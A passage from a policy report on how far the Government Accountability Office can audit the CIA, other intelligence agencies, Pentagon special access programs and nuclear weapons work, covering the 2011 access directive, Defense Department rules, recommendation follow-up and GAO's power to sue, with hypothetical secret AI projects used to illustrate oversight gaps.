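Hinton's testimony includes a dozen examples of how the CIA responded to GAO's requests. The CIA was often quick to help when GAO wanted to know about threats abroad. For GAO's review of the State Department's anthrax vaccinations, the CIA arranged a meeting within two weeks and followed up in writing. It briefed auditors on the drug trade before they traveled. During reviews of security in the Balkans, it agreed to let a GAO employee see regular intelligence reports.

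In other cases the CIA gave GAO part of what it wanted. Auditors could read National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence community's formal assessments, and take notes, but could not keep copies. For a review of radio-frequency weapons, which can damage electronics, they got one meeting and no documents on foreign research. When GAO reviewed equal opportunity and disciplinary actions at three intelligence agencies, the CIA let auditors read its personnel regulations but not the files on individual cases. The other two agencies, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave auditors full access to their files on individual dismissals and disciplinary actions.

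Among other outright refusals, the CIA would not give GAO information on overseas arrests of terrorists, although two other departments gave GAO full access to their staff and files. The CIA also refused to show GAO the forms recording that people in the Executive Office of the President had the right clearances. GAO wanted the forms for a review, requested by the House Rules Committee, of how the president's staff handled intelligence. The CIA again pointed to the committees that oversaw intelligence.

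The examples mostly support Hinton's view that the CIA was guarding against oversight more than against leaks. A clearance form is much less sensitive than an assessment of biological weapons, yet GAO could see the assessment and not the form. The terrorist arrests are a weaker example, since they could have involved the foreign partners Colby worried about. GAO was also asking about a foreign threat when it looked into radio-frequency weapons, and it still got very little beyond a single meeting, which suggests that sensitivity mattered somewhat. GAO chose the examples, and the CIA's explanations appear only as GAO reported them.

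GAO, which works mostly on request, also admitted that Congress had rarely asked it to audit the CIA. The intelligence committees, whose support mattered most, had generally not asked. This explanation was partly circular, since committees had little reason to request audits that GAO could not carry out. Staats had told Congress in 1975 that GAO seldom proposed intelligence reviews because it expected to be refused the information. Hinton expected no major change unless the intelligence committees supported one. With their support, he thought GAO could evaluate some of the CIA's basic management functions, roughly what Campbell had proposed in 1959.

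## What has changed since Congress intervened in 2010?

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee gave GAO the support Hinton had thought it needed by putting GAO's audit powers into its intelligence authorization bill, which sets policy for the intelligence agencies. In February 2010 the House passed a bill with a similar provision. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress eventually left the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the agencies, to write the rules on GAO's access. Under those rules, which date from 2011, GAO has audited how the intelligence agencies manage their contractors, buildings and security clearances. The rules still generally keep GAO from examining intelligence work itself.

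### The veto threat

The Senate's bill would have confirmed in title 31 that GAO could audit intelligence agencies for any committee with jurisdiction, but only the intelligence committees could have requested audits involving covert action or intelligence sources and methods. The House's version, as GAO described it to two senators, would have required the DNI to give GAO "access to all information" it needed for an audit that a committee with jurisdiction had requested. But the DNI could have withheld information to protect vital national security interests.

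On 15 March 2010 Peter Orszag, the White House budget director, wrote to Congress that the president's advisers would recommend a veto if either provision stayed in the bill. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that favored a larger role for GAO, quoted the letter in *Admin Threatens Veto Over GAO Role in Intel Oversight*. Orszag argued that letting GAO oversee intelligence would "fundamentally change the statutory framework" and alter how information flowed between the agencies and the intelligence committees. FAS pointed out that Leon Panetta, by then the CIA's director, had introduced a bill as a congressman in 1987 directing GAO to audit the CIA.

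Gene Dodaro, then GAO's acting head, replied three days later that Orszag's letter contained "several misstatements of law and fact." According to FAS, which obtained the reply, Dodaro wrote that the provisions would only reaffirm powers GAO already had. He said GAO did not want to displace the special relationship between the agencies and the intelligence committees. But some agencies, he wrote, had failed to cooperate even when those committees requested the work, and GAO had met resistance on subjects far from traditional intelligence.

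Both bills let other committees request GAO reviews, and Orszag's argument was strongest against those requests. But those committees wanted GAO's help. In a letter to the president, members of Congress (2010), including Senators Daniel Akaka and Bernard Sanders, said they needed GAO to review security clearances, the sharing of homeland security information, and personnel management. They added that GAO would conduct its most sensitive audits under close control at on-site facilities.

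In May the House added another GAO provision to its defense authorization bill. According to a debate transcript held by Vote Smart, one member objected that the administration had confirmed its veto threat that same day. The member also said the dispute was one reason, and perhaps the main one, that Congress still had no intelligence bill for the year.

### The compromise

In August the Senate passed an intelligence bill without any provision on GAO, and the House did not take it up. In September, Feinstein (2010), chair of the Senate intelligence committee, presented a compromise in her Senate speech *Intelligence Authorization Act*. A new section 348, now section 3308 of title 50, would require the DNI to issue a directive on GAO's access after consulting the Comptroller General. Feinstein stressed that the directive would be the DNI's own. Congress would receive it before it took effect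 and could respond as it saw fit.

The directive has to be consistent with the chapter of title 31 that contains most of GAO's powers and with the National Security Act, which governs oversight by the intelligence committees. In a letter that Feinstein placed in the record, Robert Litt, the general counsel in the DNI's office (ODNI), wrote that section 348 changed nothing in the underlying law and gave the DNI "wide latitude" to make the directive also conform to the relevant opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Section 348 does not mention those opinions. The best known, from 1988, concluded that GAO had no right to intelligence information, and the original bills were meant to overcome it. Litt made clear that the administration was dropping its veto threat on the basis of his interpretation of section 348, and he asked the committee's leaders to confirm that they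 shared it.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the law left the Director of National Intelligence "far too much authority" over what Congress could see (*Congress Compromises with Executive Branch on Oversight of Intel Community*). Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, was more hopeful and called the law "a foothold" (reported in emptywheel, *the compromise intelligence authorization*, 2010).

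POGO's worry looked justified the next spring, when a congressional official told FAS that the first draft of the directive was "shockingly bad." It would have let agencies withhold information on intelligence budgets, along with personnel information that might reveal an agency's strategy, capabilities or operations. Its definition of intelligence also included military and law enforcement information related to national security. The final version was milder, but the draft could have left GAO with less access than before the law, because auditors already had good access to the military intelligence agencies.

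### What the directive gives GAO

The final text, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), or ICD 114, took effect on 30 June 2011. Its policy is that intelligence agencies cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible" and answer requests on time. They should generally hand over finished intelligence reports relevant to a review, information about running a government-wide program, and anything already public.

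The most useful clauses limit how agencies can refuse GAO. An agency may not deny GAO access categorically, or withhold information solely because the main intelligence budget pays for the program. The FBI had used that argument in 2009 to withhold its vacancy numbers. An agency that decides GAO should not see something must explore other ways to meet the request. It must justify any refusal in writing, with a copy to ODNI.

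For its part, GAO must put its requests in writing, explain their purpose, name the people who will see the material and show that they hold the right clearances. It also needs approved storage to keep classified records.

But when GAO reviews "core national intelligence capabilities and activities," the directive generally bars agencies from giving it information that falls within the purview of the intelligence committees. Core work includes collection operations, intelligence analyses and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and intelligence funding. Agencies may not share information on covert action or on intelligence sources and methods in any review, and the old exemptions for unvouchered spending remain.

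Since those committees oversee nearly everything the agencies do, GAO's access depends heavily on what counts as core. The directive gives examples but doesn't define the term. One example is funding, which is striking because tracking public money is GAO's oldest job and the agencies' accounts were in poor shape. In March 2011, according to FAS, the Senate intelligence committee reported that most of the agencies could not produce financial statements fit for an audit. The CIA had submitted its accounts to an independent auditor, who could not gather enough facts to give an opinion.

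Outside core work, the directive states that agencies "may on a case-by-case basis provide information." This is hard to reconcile with the preceding paragraph, which states that they "shall" generally cooperate with GAO's audits. An official who wants to help with an audit of hiring, for example, can rely on the earlier paragraph, while a reluctant one can treat the later paragraph as permission to decide either way. A congressional official quoted in FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* had read the passage dozens of times and come away with "a different take every time."

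In April 2011, before the directive took effect, Dodaro wrote to the DNI welcoming its presumption of cooperation and its procedures for settling disputes. But he worried about the passage on core work, because agencies had previously refused GAO access by taking a "very expansive view" of what counted as intelligence. The directive leaves each decision about access to the head of the agency that produced the information. GAO can ask more senior officials at that agency to review a refusal, but the directive provides for no appeal outside the executive branch.

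If an intelligence agency ran a secret AI project, GAO's access under the directive would differ from one part of the project to another. GAO could probably examine how the agency granted the engineers security clearances or maintained the building. But the project's budget would fall under the restriction on intelligence funding, and the agency could withhold test results by treating them as analytical techniques.

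### How the CIA applies it

The CIA issued its own regulation, AR 13-5, in October 2011, and McClanahan attached a declassified copy to his 2022 testimony. Its list of subjects to withhold from GAO closely follows ODNI's, but two changes make it broader. It omits the word "core," a limit Dodaro had worried agencies would stretch, and it adds "intelligence capabilities related to national intelligence activities," a phrase that could cover most of what the CIA has.

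AR 13-5 also covers requests that GAO makes for an intelligence committee. Suppose the Senate committee asks GAO to find out whether the CIA tests an AI tool properly. The CIA's contact person must generally keep anything on the prohibited list out of the answer to GAO. The contact person puts that material in a separate response and tells GAO that it will go directly to the committee. The committee would therefore receive the test results without GAO's auditors seeing them, even though it had asked the auditors to evaluate them.

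This rule has some merit, because Congress still gets the information and fewer people see it. But the 1988 opinion treats the intelligence committees as Congress's only channel for secrets, which gives the CIA little reason to refuse auditors sent by one of those committees. The committee would have to rely on its own staff to judge the results, though it may have turned to GAO because those staff lacked the time or training.

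McClanahan described a 2019 meeting at which a congressional aide saw no need for reform, saying that agencies did not refuse GAO when it was working for an intelligence committee. AR 13-5 shows that CIA policy contradicted this claim. However, McClanahan cites no particular refusal under the regulation, so it is unclear how often the CIA has used it against an intelligence committee's request.

### Audits that went through

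GAO soon tested the new rules by reviewing the contractors who work for the intelligence agencies. The Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on the review in June 2014, and FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) reported on the published record. Senator Thomas Carper complained that Congress lacked "the full picture" of who these contractors were and why the agencies used them. Timothy DiNapoli, testifying for GAO, said the directive had created a presumption of cooperation and prevented categorical denials of access. He also said the DNI had responded to GAO's draft with specific steps for improvement.

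ODNI's second-in-command, Stephanie O'Sullivan, also supported GAO's role. She compared it to having someone else proofread a term paper, because a student can read the paper fifty times and miss the same typo every time. The committee was not one of the two intelligence committees, so the hearing was some evidence that other committees could benefit too. The number of contractors and the cost of their contracts stayed classified.

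In September 2022 GAO issued public and classified versions of a review of how the government used commercial satellite imagery. The review covered the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes images. GAO recommended that the DNI make sure both agencies set performance goals for using commercial images. It also recommended defining who was responsible for buying analysis from companies.

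This review came closer to intelligence collection than a study of contractors did. But both agencies belong to the Defense Department, and military intelligence agencies had been relatively open to GAO before 2010. The directive generally gives priority to a department's own access rules, except for national intelligence funded through the main intelligence budget. The review is therefore weaker evidence of a change than a comparable audit of the CIA would be.

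The clearest contrast with 2010 is in GAO's work on security clearances, a subject on which members of Congress had told the president they needed its help. For *Personnel Security Clearances*, GAO examined the data ODNI used to oversee the clearance process and found most of it unreliable. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO's July letter to the acting DNI, reports that more than 60 percent of the selected data for fiscal 2024 was unreliable. GAO needed detailed data for this work from an office whose lawyers had once insisted on wide latitude over GAO's access. The subject made access easier, because clearances are a government-wide program and the directive favors giving GAO information on how such programs run.

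### What became of the recommendations

A 2022 law requires GAO to send the DNI and the intelligence committees a list of its open recommendations every September through 2028. The DNI then has 120 days to report on each recommendation. The first list is GAO (2023), and later lists update its count of open recommendations.

| September | Recommendations to the DNI since July 2011 | Still open | Share still open |
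|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 63 | 64% |
| 2024 | 108 | 39 | 36% |
| 2025 | 122 | 44 | 36% |
| 2026 | 139 | 57 | 41% |

The large drop in open recommendations came in the year after the first list. GAO found that ODNI had implemented only 31 percent of GAO's recommendations by 2023, and that just 39 were open a year later. The new law probably helped by forcing ODNI to go through the backlog. Better record-keeping may also explain some of the improvement, because in 2023 GAO could not assess some of the steps ODNI had taken.

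Progress has since slowed. GAO (2025) reported that ODNI had implemented 72 recommendations, or 59 percent of the total. By September 2026, ODNI had implemented 76, according to GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*, but the share had fallen to 55 percent because GAO had made 17 new recommendations while ODNI implemented four more. GAO still counted 44 open recommendations in June 2026, so ODNI had probably received most of the new ones only a few months earlier.

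Even with five years to act, ODNI has implemented a smaller share of GAO's recommendations than agencies have overall. GAO reported in January 2026 that agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations it made five years earlier, compared with 48 percent for ODNI.

ODNI has also become less forthcoming about whether it agrees with GAO. It never answered the 2024 list, which its officials blamed on internal delays caused partly by leadership changes. Of the 44 recommendations open in September 2025, it had agreed with seven and given no formal written comment on the other 37. A year later it had taken no position on 50 of 57, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Intelligence Director's Office Hasn't Said Yes or No* (2026), a blog post based on GAO's full letter.

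ODNI may agree with a recommendation even when the list shows no comment from it, because GAO records a position only when ODNI comments formally in writing on a draft. In a January 2024 report, GAO asked ODNI to make secure facilities more accessible to employees with disabilities. The list shows no comment from ODNI, but Bureaucracy Times found a footnote in which GAO noted that ODNI had accepted the recommendations in a sensitive version of the report.

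These figures are a poor measure of access. An audit that an agency blocks completely produces no recommendations, so it cannot lower the rate. The rate may also be low because GAO saw everything and recommended something ODNI found expensive or inconvenient. The figures cover only recommendations addressed to the DNI, so they are weak evidence of whether the CIA lets auditors in.

### Real access, or the old refusal in writing?

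The number of recommendations is better evidence of cooperation than the implementation rate. GAO could hardly have made 139 recommendations to the DNI without a fair amount of cooperation, and in 2008 it had complained that it did not get enough cooperation for "meaningful reviews" of the intelligence agencies. ODNI implemented all 20 of GAO's recommendations to it from 2011 through 2013. Of the six recommendations GAO wanted the acting DNI to prioritize in July 2026, four were sensitive or classified, on subjects that included counterterrorism and the oversight of business systems.

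Dodaro's own testimony was less encouraging. In April 2018, by then Comptroller General, he told a House appropriations subcommittee that GAO had recently been able to examine matters such as facilities and contract management at the intelligence agencies. When asked, he agreed that he needed both more support from Congress and a clear direction to the agencies that GAO had this authority. A year later he testified that GAO had "more difficulties when the request comes from non-intelligence committees." He thought GAO could do more on management and on whether the agencies' investments paid off. In 2020 he reported "the same status as it was last year," and he repeated the point in 2021.

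McClanahan, who quoted this testimony, concluded that the DNI had simply written down the agencies' "original hard-line position" and that the directive left GAO with "basically nothing" to investigate. The first claim is largely right about collection, analysis and covert action. Before 2011 the CIA generally refused GAO on these subjects by citing the intelligence committees, and now it can also cite a directive that Congress ordered. The second claim goes too far, because GAO has audited the agencies' contractors and clearances, which the intelligence committees also oversee. GAO does have access to management information, but Dodaro's experience suggests that this access depends heavily on which committee is asking.

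Congress had not amended section 348 by January 2022, according to the text in the US Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021), and ODNI's archive still holds the 2011 version of the directive. The law Congress passed later in 2022 deals with following up on GAO's recommendations, not with what auditors may see.

Section 348 allows the DNI to amend the directive at any time, as long as the DNI consults the Comptroller General, keeps to the same two bodies of law and sends the new text to Congress with any comments from GAO. An amendment takes effect after 60 days, or sooner if the DNI decides that national security requires it. A DNI could therefore widen auditors' access to a secret AI project, or try to narrow it, without a vote in Congress.

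## What does GAO see of secret weapons and nuclear programs?

GAO has had much better access to secret weapons and nuclear programs than to the CIA. The Defense Department's policy is to show auditors every record the law does not exempt, and its senior officials can admit GAO staff to special access programs for particular projects. GAO had auditors in the field in the nuclear weapons complex within a few years of the Second World War. Most of what they have published concerns money, schedules, security and management.

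### Why the Pentagon has been more open

The Defense Department already had a directive on GAO's "comprehensive audits," dated July 1958, when Comptroller General Campbell proposed a broader audit of the CIA in May 1959. The department replaced it with *General Accounting Office Access to Records* (1982). Its current rules are in *Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Comptroller General Requests for Access to Records* (2009), last amended in 2018. Under these rules, officials should answer GAO "quickly, and as completely as practicable" and settle most requests informally, at the lowest level that can handle them. GAO can also get the department's final internal audit reports and the working papers behind them. The CIA had withheld most such material in 1960.

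Under the 2009 rules, Defense Department officials may not categorically refuse to give GAO foreign intelligence records, and they need a legitimate reason for each refusal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*, this was the first time the department had explicitly said that GAO could receive such records. The DNI adopted a similar ban on categorical refusals more than two years later.

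The law partly explains why GAO's access differs between the Pentagon and the CIA. The Justice Department's 1988 opinion is about intelligence information and foreign policy, and a bomber's cost records normally involve neither. The exception that stops GAO from suing over foreign intelligence records would not normally cover those cost records either.

Demand from Congress probably matters more than the law. The armed services and appropriations committees decide on weapons spending every year and had long used GAO's analysis, while the intelligence committees rarely asked for audits of the CIA. The law also doesn't explain why the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were more open with Hinton's auditors than the CIA was, since all three are intelligence agencies and the 1988 opinion applies equally to them. But the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to the Defense Department,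 which was used to auditors.

The Pentagon guards war plans more closely and generally shows them only to people with an essential role in writing, reviewing or carrying them out. If GAO asks for one, the department's policy office has 21 days to decide. GAO can appeal a refusal to the head of that office, who has another 14 days. Plans for helping civilian authorities are easier to get, at least up to the Secret level.

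The department's openness to GAO also does not cover other agencies' records. If the Pentagon holds a CIA assessment of a foreign missile, the CIA decides whether GAO may have it, and Pentagon officials should refer the auditors to the CIA. GAO could therefore have full access to an American missile defense program without seeing the intelligence on the missiles the program is supposed to stop.

### Getting into a special access program

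The Pentagon's special access programs fall into three groups: intelligence, acquisition (which includes weapons development), and operations and support (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The department's directive on these programs did not mention GAO before July 2010.

The 2010 version of the Defense Department directive set two conditions for admitting GAO staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*. The auditor needed the right clearance, and the director of the department's central office for special access programs had to agree after consulting the leaders of a defense or intelligence committee. The federation pointed out that the Pentagon was allowing GAO a role in overseeing intelligence while the Obama administration was trying to prevent it.

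The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets the current rules. Officials "may" admit eligible GAO staff "for specific projects," so an auditor admitted for one review has no automatic right to return for another. The director of the central office must first consult the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees, unless legislation already gives GAO a task involving special access programs. Congress can therefore make entry easier by writing the audit into law, though "may" still leaves officials some discretion.

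For anyone from the legislative branch, either the deputy secretary of defense or the director of the central office approves access. The general requirements for access are:

- a nomination from someone already in the program who can judge whether the candidate needs to know about it
- a Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the program, and an acceptable background investigation or continuous vetting
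- willingness to take a random polygraph test, which generally cannot be the only basis for granting access
- a signed indoctrination and nondisclosure agreement for the program

Needing a nomination could be awkward for an auditor, because the people best placed to nominate them are those who work in the program under audit. The central office handles the paperwork itself for members of Congress and committee staff. It would make sense for the office to do the same for GAO, but the paragraph on GAO does not mention this.

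Auditors also have to work with special access material in accredited facilities, and the central office accredits the ones in the Capitol complex. If a record is extremely sensitive or highly classified, officials and GAO can agree on an alternative to handing over a copy. The central office also keeps records of the special access information that Congress receives, under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024).

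The table compares GAO's access with that of other people who work in or for Congress. A "waived" program is one whose existence the government does not acknowledge and which the secretary of defense has exempted from the usual reports to Congress.

| Who | Most special access programs | Waived programs |
|---|---|---|
| Defense committee members | All within the committee's jurisdiction | Chair and senior minority member only |
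| Defense committee staff | One aide from each party may get access to all within the committee's jurisdiction | Staff directors and one security manager only |
| Other members of Congress | Possible, after consultation with committee leaders | Only if the secretary or deputy secretary approves |
| Aides in members' personal offices | None | None |
| GAO auditors | Possible for specific projects, after consultation | No specific rule |

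Waived programs are the biggest gap in GAO's access. Even the documents that justify a waived program's budget go only to the committees' staff directors. The rules do not expressly bar GAO, but someone has to request an audit first. Only a handful of people in Congress would know the program exists. If the Pentagon put a secret AI project in this category, those few people would have to decide whether to involve GAO, and they could not discuss the decision with most of their committee.

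Auditors might see only part of a program. The department groups its special access programs under "umbrellas," which it divides into compartments and sub-compartments. A person with access to one level normally has access to everything below it, but not to other compartments at the same level. This suits an audit of one aircraft's budget, but it would work less well for an AI model that several secret programs used for different purposes, because auditors with access to one compartment could miss a problem that had already appeared in another.

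GAO may also find it harder to get access after a program closes. When the department closes a program, it may archive the information under the old restrictions. Only a few special access offices then keep their access, and they may admit others as necessary "to inform current activities." GAO could argue that an audit of why a program failed would inform current programs, but it would have to persuade those offices.

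### When the Pentagon says no

If GAO asks for a secret missile's test results and the program's managers think they can withhold them, the managers may do so while lawyers check whether a legal exemption applies. The question can go up to the department's general counsel if necessary. If the lawyers find no exemption, the managers should release the results.

If an exemption applies, the managers should still look for another way to give GAO the information it needs. They must keep detailed records of the refusal and make sure the secretary of defense, or of the military department concerned, knows the reason for it.

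The Comptroller General can then write to the Secretary of Defense, who has 20 days to respond and must review the earlier refusals. If the secretary still refuses, the reply must give the precise legal basis. Refusing GAO is therefore a lot of work for a Defense Department manager, who has to defend the decision to lawyers and eventually to the secretary. Under the DNI's directive for intelligence agencies, the decision stays with the head of the agency that produced the information.

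This procedure covers requests for records. The paragraph on admitting GAO staff to special access programs sets no deadline for a decision and provides no way to appeal, so officials could leave an auditor waiting without ever formally refusing a record.

### What auditors found in special access programs

GAO was examining special access programs well before the department's directive mentioned GAO. *Information Security* (GAO, 1986) looked at how a defense contractor kept track of classified documents from one such program. The contract was a "carve-out," meaning that the part of the department responsible for the contract had to oversee the contractor's security in place of the Pentagon's usual inspectors.

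GAO found that the permanent security representative stationed at the plant was not continuously overseeing the document-tracking system, partly because of the amount of other security work. An outsider could notice this fairly easily without understanding the technology, by comparing what the representative was supposed to check with what they actually checked. GAO concluded that the Defense Department needed to inspect special access contracts.

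The finding seems to have come early enough to be useful. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) reported that the Defense Department had increased the number of organizations that reviewed or monitored these programs. But some of those organizations had trouble getting access in time, so slow access evidently affected others besides Congress's auditors. The Air Force and the Navy were also not fully complying with the department's reporting requirements. Others were also pressing for better security, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to GAO.

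The department is now extending the carve-out arrangement. By July 2029, security oversight of all special access contracts will move from the Pentagon's central security agency to offices chosen by the parts of the department that run the programs. Those offices must at least match the standards and inspection frequency in the government's manual for contractors. This may work well, since the offices will know the programs better than a central agency could. But it also leaves more of the checking to the organizations that run the programs, and in 1986 GAO found that one of them was not keeping up with its checks.

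A later GAO report, *DOD's Risk Analysis of Its Critical Infrastructure Omits Highly Sensitive Assets* (2008), examined how the military decides which facilities and systems it most needs to protect. The report is listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Government Accountability Office Reports on Secrecy and Security Policy*. Secrecy can easily cause such omissions, because the people who list critical assets may not know about all of them. The 2024 rules now require managers to make sure that someone evaluates whether anything in a special access program is a critical asset. GAO may have influenced this requirement, though the department may have had other reasons for it.

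GAO's recent work on special operations forces, whose missions are often secret, also deals mainly with management. In 2016 Congress strengthened the role of a civilian Pentagon office that oversees what these forces buy. According to the website Legis1, GAO found a decade later that Pentagon policy still did not fully enable the office to do this job. GAO could reach this finding by comparing what Congress had told the office to do with what the Pentagon's rules let it do, without judging the equipment itself.

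### Nuclear weapons

According to GAO's account of its own history, until the end of the Second World War it mostly checked whether government payments were legal, and agencies sent it their records to examine in Washington. Soon after the war, GAO had auditors in the field at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons work. Holmes & Narver, a contractor that started work for the commission in 1948, described in *Methods and Procedures* consulting GAO's auditors and the commission's own local auditor when it wrote its accounting rules.

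These auditors were checking spending, as their colleagues at the CIA were then doing. But GAO's nuclear work kept expanding after its auditors left the CIA. In about 1971, GAO reviewed five of the commission's large construction projects, which it chose itself because Congress was interested in the subject. It examined their costs, schedules and design changes. *Cost, Schedule, and Design Aspects of Selected Atomic Energy Commission Construction Projects* cites GAO's ordinary audit laws of 1921 and 1950 as its authority, so GAO needed no special nuclear statute for this work.

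The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Contractors run its laboratories, as they did under its predecessors. A Senate subcommittee chairman asked GAO how vulnerable the department's research laboratories were to fraud, waste and abuse. For its report, *Internal Control Weaknesses at Department of Energy Research Laboratories*, GAO examined payroll, purchasing and property at six laboratories, including Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. GAO could therefore do at a weapons laboratory roughly what it had wanted to do at the CIA.

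The Federation of American Scientists also lists GAO reports on more sensitive nuclear subjects. A 2008 report on Los Alamos, where scientists design nuclear weapons, covered the security of classified data, controls on nuclear material, safety, and weaknesses in project management. In 2012 GAO reported on how the process for choosing nuclear targets had changed since 1991. Nuclear targeting is among the most secret military subjects, so the 2012 report is strong evidence that secrecy alone does not keep auditors out.

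But access to a laboratory does not guarantee that auditors can follow all of its money, because the contractor that runs it hires subcontractors. HeraldNet's *Feds not keeping tabs on billions spent at Hanford* describes a GAO review of Energy Department contracts, including those at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. Some subcontracts had gone more than six years without an audit for overcharges, and the government has only six years to recover that money.

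GAO also found that the Energy Department was not keeping close track of who owned its contractors. Of the 28 companies and organizations that owned its main contracts in 2016, 24 also held nearly 3,000 subcontracts worth about $927 million. Some held subcontracts under their own main contracts, so they were on both sides of the deal.

A frontier AI project at a weapons laboratory could have similar problems. The laboratory might buy computing time from one company and hire another to test the model, and both might have ties to the contractor running the laboratory. GAO's experience at the Energy Department suggests that its auditors could find these ties, and that the department might not have looked for them first.

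### How a secret audit becomes public

The Pentagon reviews each GAO draft for accuracy and, when GAO asks, for secrets. The Department of Defense's *Engaging with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on GAO Audits* (2020) describes the procedure. One office leads the department's side of the audit from start to finish, with help from other offices that have a stake in the subject.

Officials can first raise concerns about sensitive material at the exit conference, before there is a formal draft. GAO goes through its statement of facts with them there, and they can also point out errors. GAO then sends the draft to the offices involved, which review it for security while they prepare their comments on its findings. For each passage they want to keep from the public, reviewers identify the information, how secret it is and why GAO should withhold it. They also suggest specific changes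 so that the report can be released.

The lead office combines these responses and sends them to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, which clears material for publication. GAO gets the result and can then prepare its public version. That version must also leave out some unclassified information that the department considers too sensitive for worldwide release.

This review gives the audited department a chance to soften a report, since its officials propose new wording for the passages they consider secret. But they have to give reasons, and GAO can send Congress the full classified version. The suggested wording may also help the public, because GAO might otherwise have to drop a whole passage.

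The review doesn't have to delay publication much, because officials do it during the usual comment period. GAO issued the public and classified versions of its satellite imagery report in the same month. A dispute can take much longer, as one did over GAO's report on the missing uranium.

If the Pentagon formally disagrees with a GAO recommendation, it considers that recommendation closed. GAO does its own follow-up, and Congress should not use the Pentagon's count of closed recommendations to measure how many problems the department has fixed.

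### What this access tends to miss

The published reports probably make GAO's work on secret programs look narrower than it is. The federation's list covers secrecy and security policy, so it includes many reports on clearances and classified documents, and some of GAO's most sensitive work may have no public version. GAO does sometimes deal with technical subjects, as in its 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapons, subtitled *DOD Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Vulnerabilities*.

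GAO is best placed to find problems that show up in records. Its auditors can compare a program's cost with its budget, its progress with its schedule, or a security officer's duties with the officer's actual work. They have more trouble judging whether a secret technology will work as its designers expect, because the answer may depend on tests they cannot run themselves.

Two Pentagon offices, both part of the executive branch, also do some of this work. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation picks out secret weapons programs whose testing needs oversight, and another office independently estimates what secret programs will cost. With the right access, GAO can ask for their results and check whether a program's managers acted on them.

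GAO could use the same approach for a secret Defense Department AI project if someone independent of the developers had tested the model thoroughly. The auditors could compare the test results with what the project's managers had told Congress. If nobody had run such tests, GAO could report that, but it would need its own technical experts and access to the model to find out what the tests would have shown.

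## What can GAO do when an agency refuses?

GAO can sue federal agencies for most of their records. It first sued a federal official over access to records in 2002, after Vice President Dick Cheney refused to say whom his energy advisers had met. A judge dismissed the case. Congress strengthened GAO's power to sue in 2017, but six agencies still withheld some or all of the information GAO wanted for a review, published in September 2026, that had nothing to do with intelligence.

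### From a demand letter to a lawsuit

Section 716 of title 31, which gives GAO its right to records, also sets out what it can do about a refusal:

1. If an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General may write to the head of the agency. The letter must state GAO's legal authority to inspect the record and its reason for doing so.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it.
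3. If GAO still cannot inspect the record, the Comptroller General may file a report with Congress, the president, the White House budget director, the attorney general and the agency head.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington. If the court orders the agency to produce the record, it can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO therefore has to wait at least 40 days after the demand letter before it can sue. The wait from the first refusal may be much longer, because the law does not define a "reasonable time" and GAO normally tries to negotiate first.

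During the second 20 days, the president or the budget director can also block a suit over internal deliberations or law enforcement records by signing a certificate with a complete explanation.

GAO can also subpoena records from people outside the government if a law or an agreement gives it access to them. This power could help GAO examine a secret AI project that depended on a private company. But the exceptions that block lawsuits also block subpoenas, so GAO could not subpoena the company's records if the president had designated the work as foreign intelligence.

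### Walker v. Cheney

In January 2001 President George W. Bush asked Cheney to lead a group of senior officials in drafting an energy policy. That April, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked GAO to find out how the group worked. GAO asked whom the officials had met, when and about what, how they had chosen these people, and how much the work had cost. It also asked for notes and minutes but later dropped that request.

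Cheney's office provided some papers on costs and refused the rest. It argued, much as the Justice Department had in 1988, that GAO could check spending but had no authority to examine how the president's advisers made policy. GAO sent a demand letter in July 2001, filed its report in August and sued in February 2002. The White House never issued a certificate to block the suit.

Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. He ruled that David Walker, then Comptroller General, lacked standing because he had not shown the concrete injury that the Constitution requires of anyone who sues in federal court. Walker had no personal stake in the records and wanted them only as Congress's agent. Bates thought Congress's own injury was too vague, because it amounted to a general interest in overseeing the government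 and writing laws. No chamber or committee of Congress had subpoenaed the records or authorized the suit.

Bates had a reasonable concern about letting two members of Congress draw the courts into a fight with the White House. But in 1980 Congress as a whole had given the Comptroller General the power to sue, in a law the president signed. That law did not require further support from Congress, but the ruling made the power depend on it.

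GAO did not appeal. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, so GAO could have tried again in another case. Instead it announced that it would want explicit support from at least one full committee with jurisdiction before suing for records again. Agencies could therefore expect GAO to sue rarely, especially when the party in the White House also controlled the committees.

The dispute also took about 20 months from the first request to the ruling. A frontier AI project could train a model, use it and replace it in that time.

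### What the 2017 act changed

Congress responded in January 2017 with the GAO Access and Oversight Act. The Department of Health and Human Services had refused to give GAO access to the national database of newly hired workers. One part of the act settled that dispute by establishing that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's right to records.

The other part authorizes the Comptroller General to obtain the records GAO needs for its audits, evaluations and investigations, "including through the bringing of civil actions." It also requires courts to treat this authorization as in force until Congress repeals it. GAO can now answer Bates's objection that nobody in Congress had authorized the suit.

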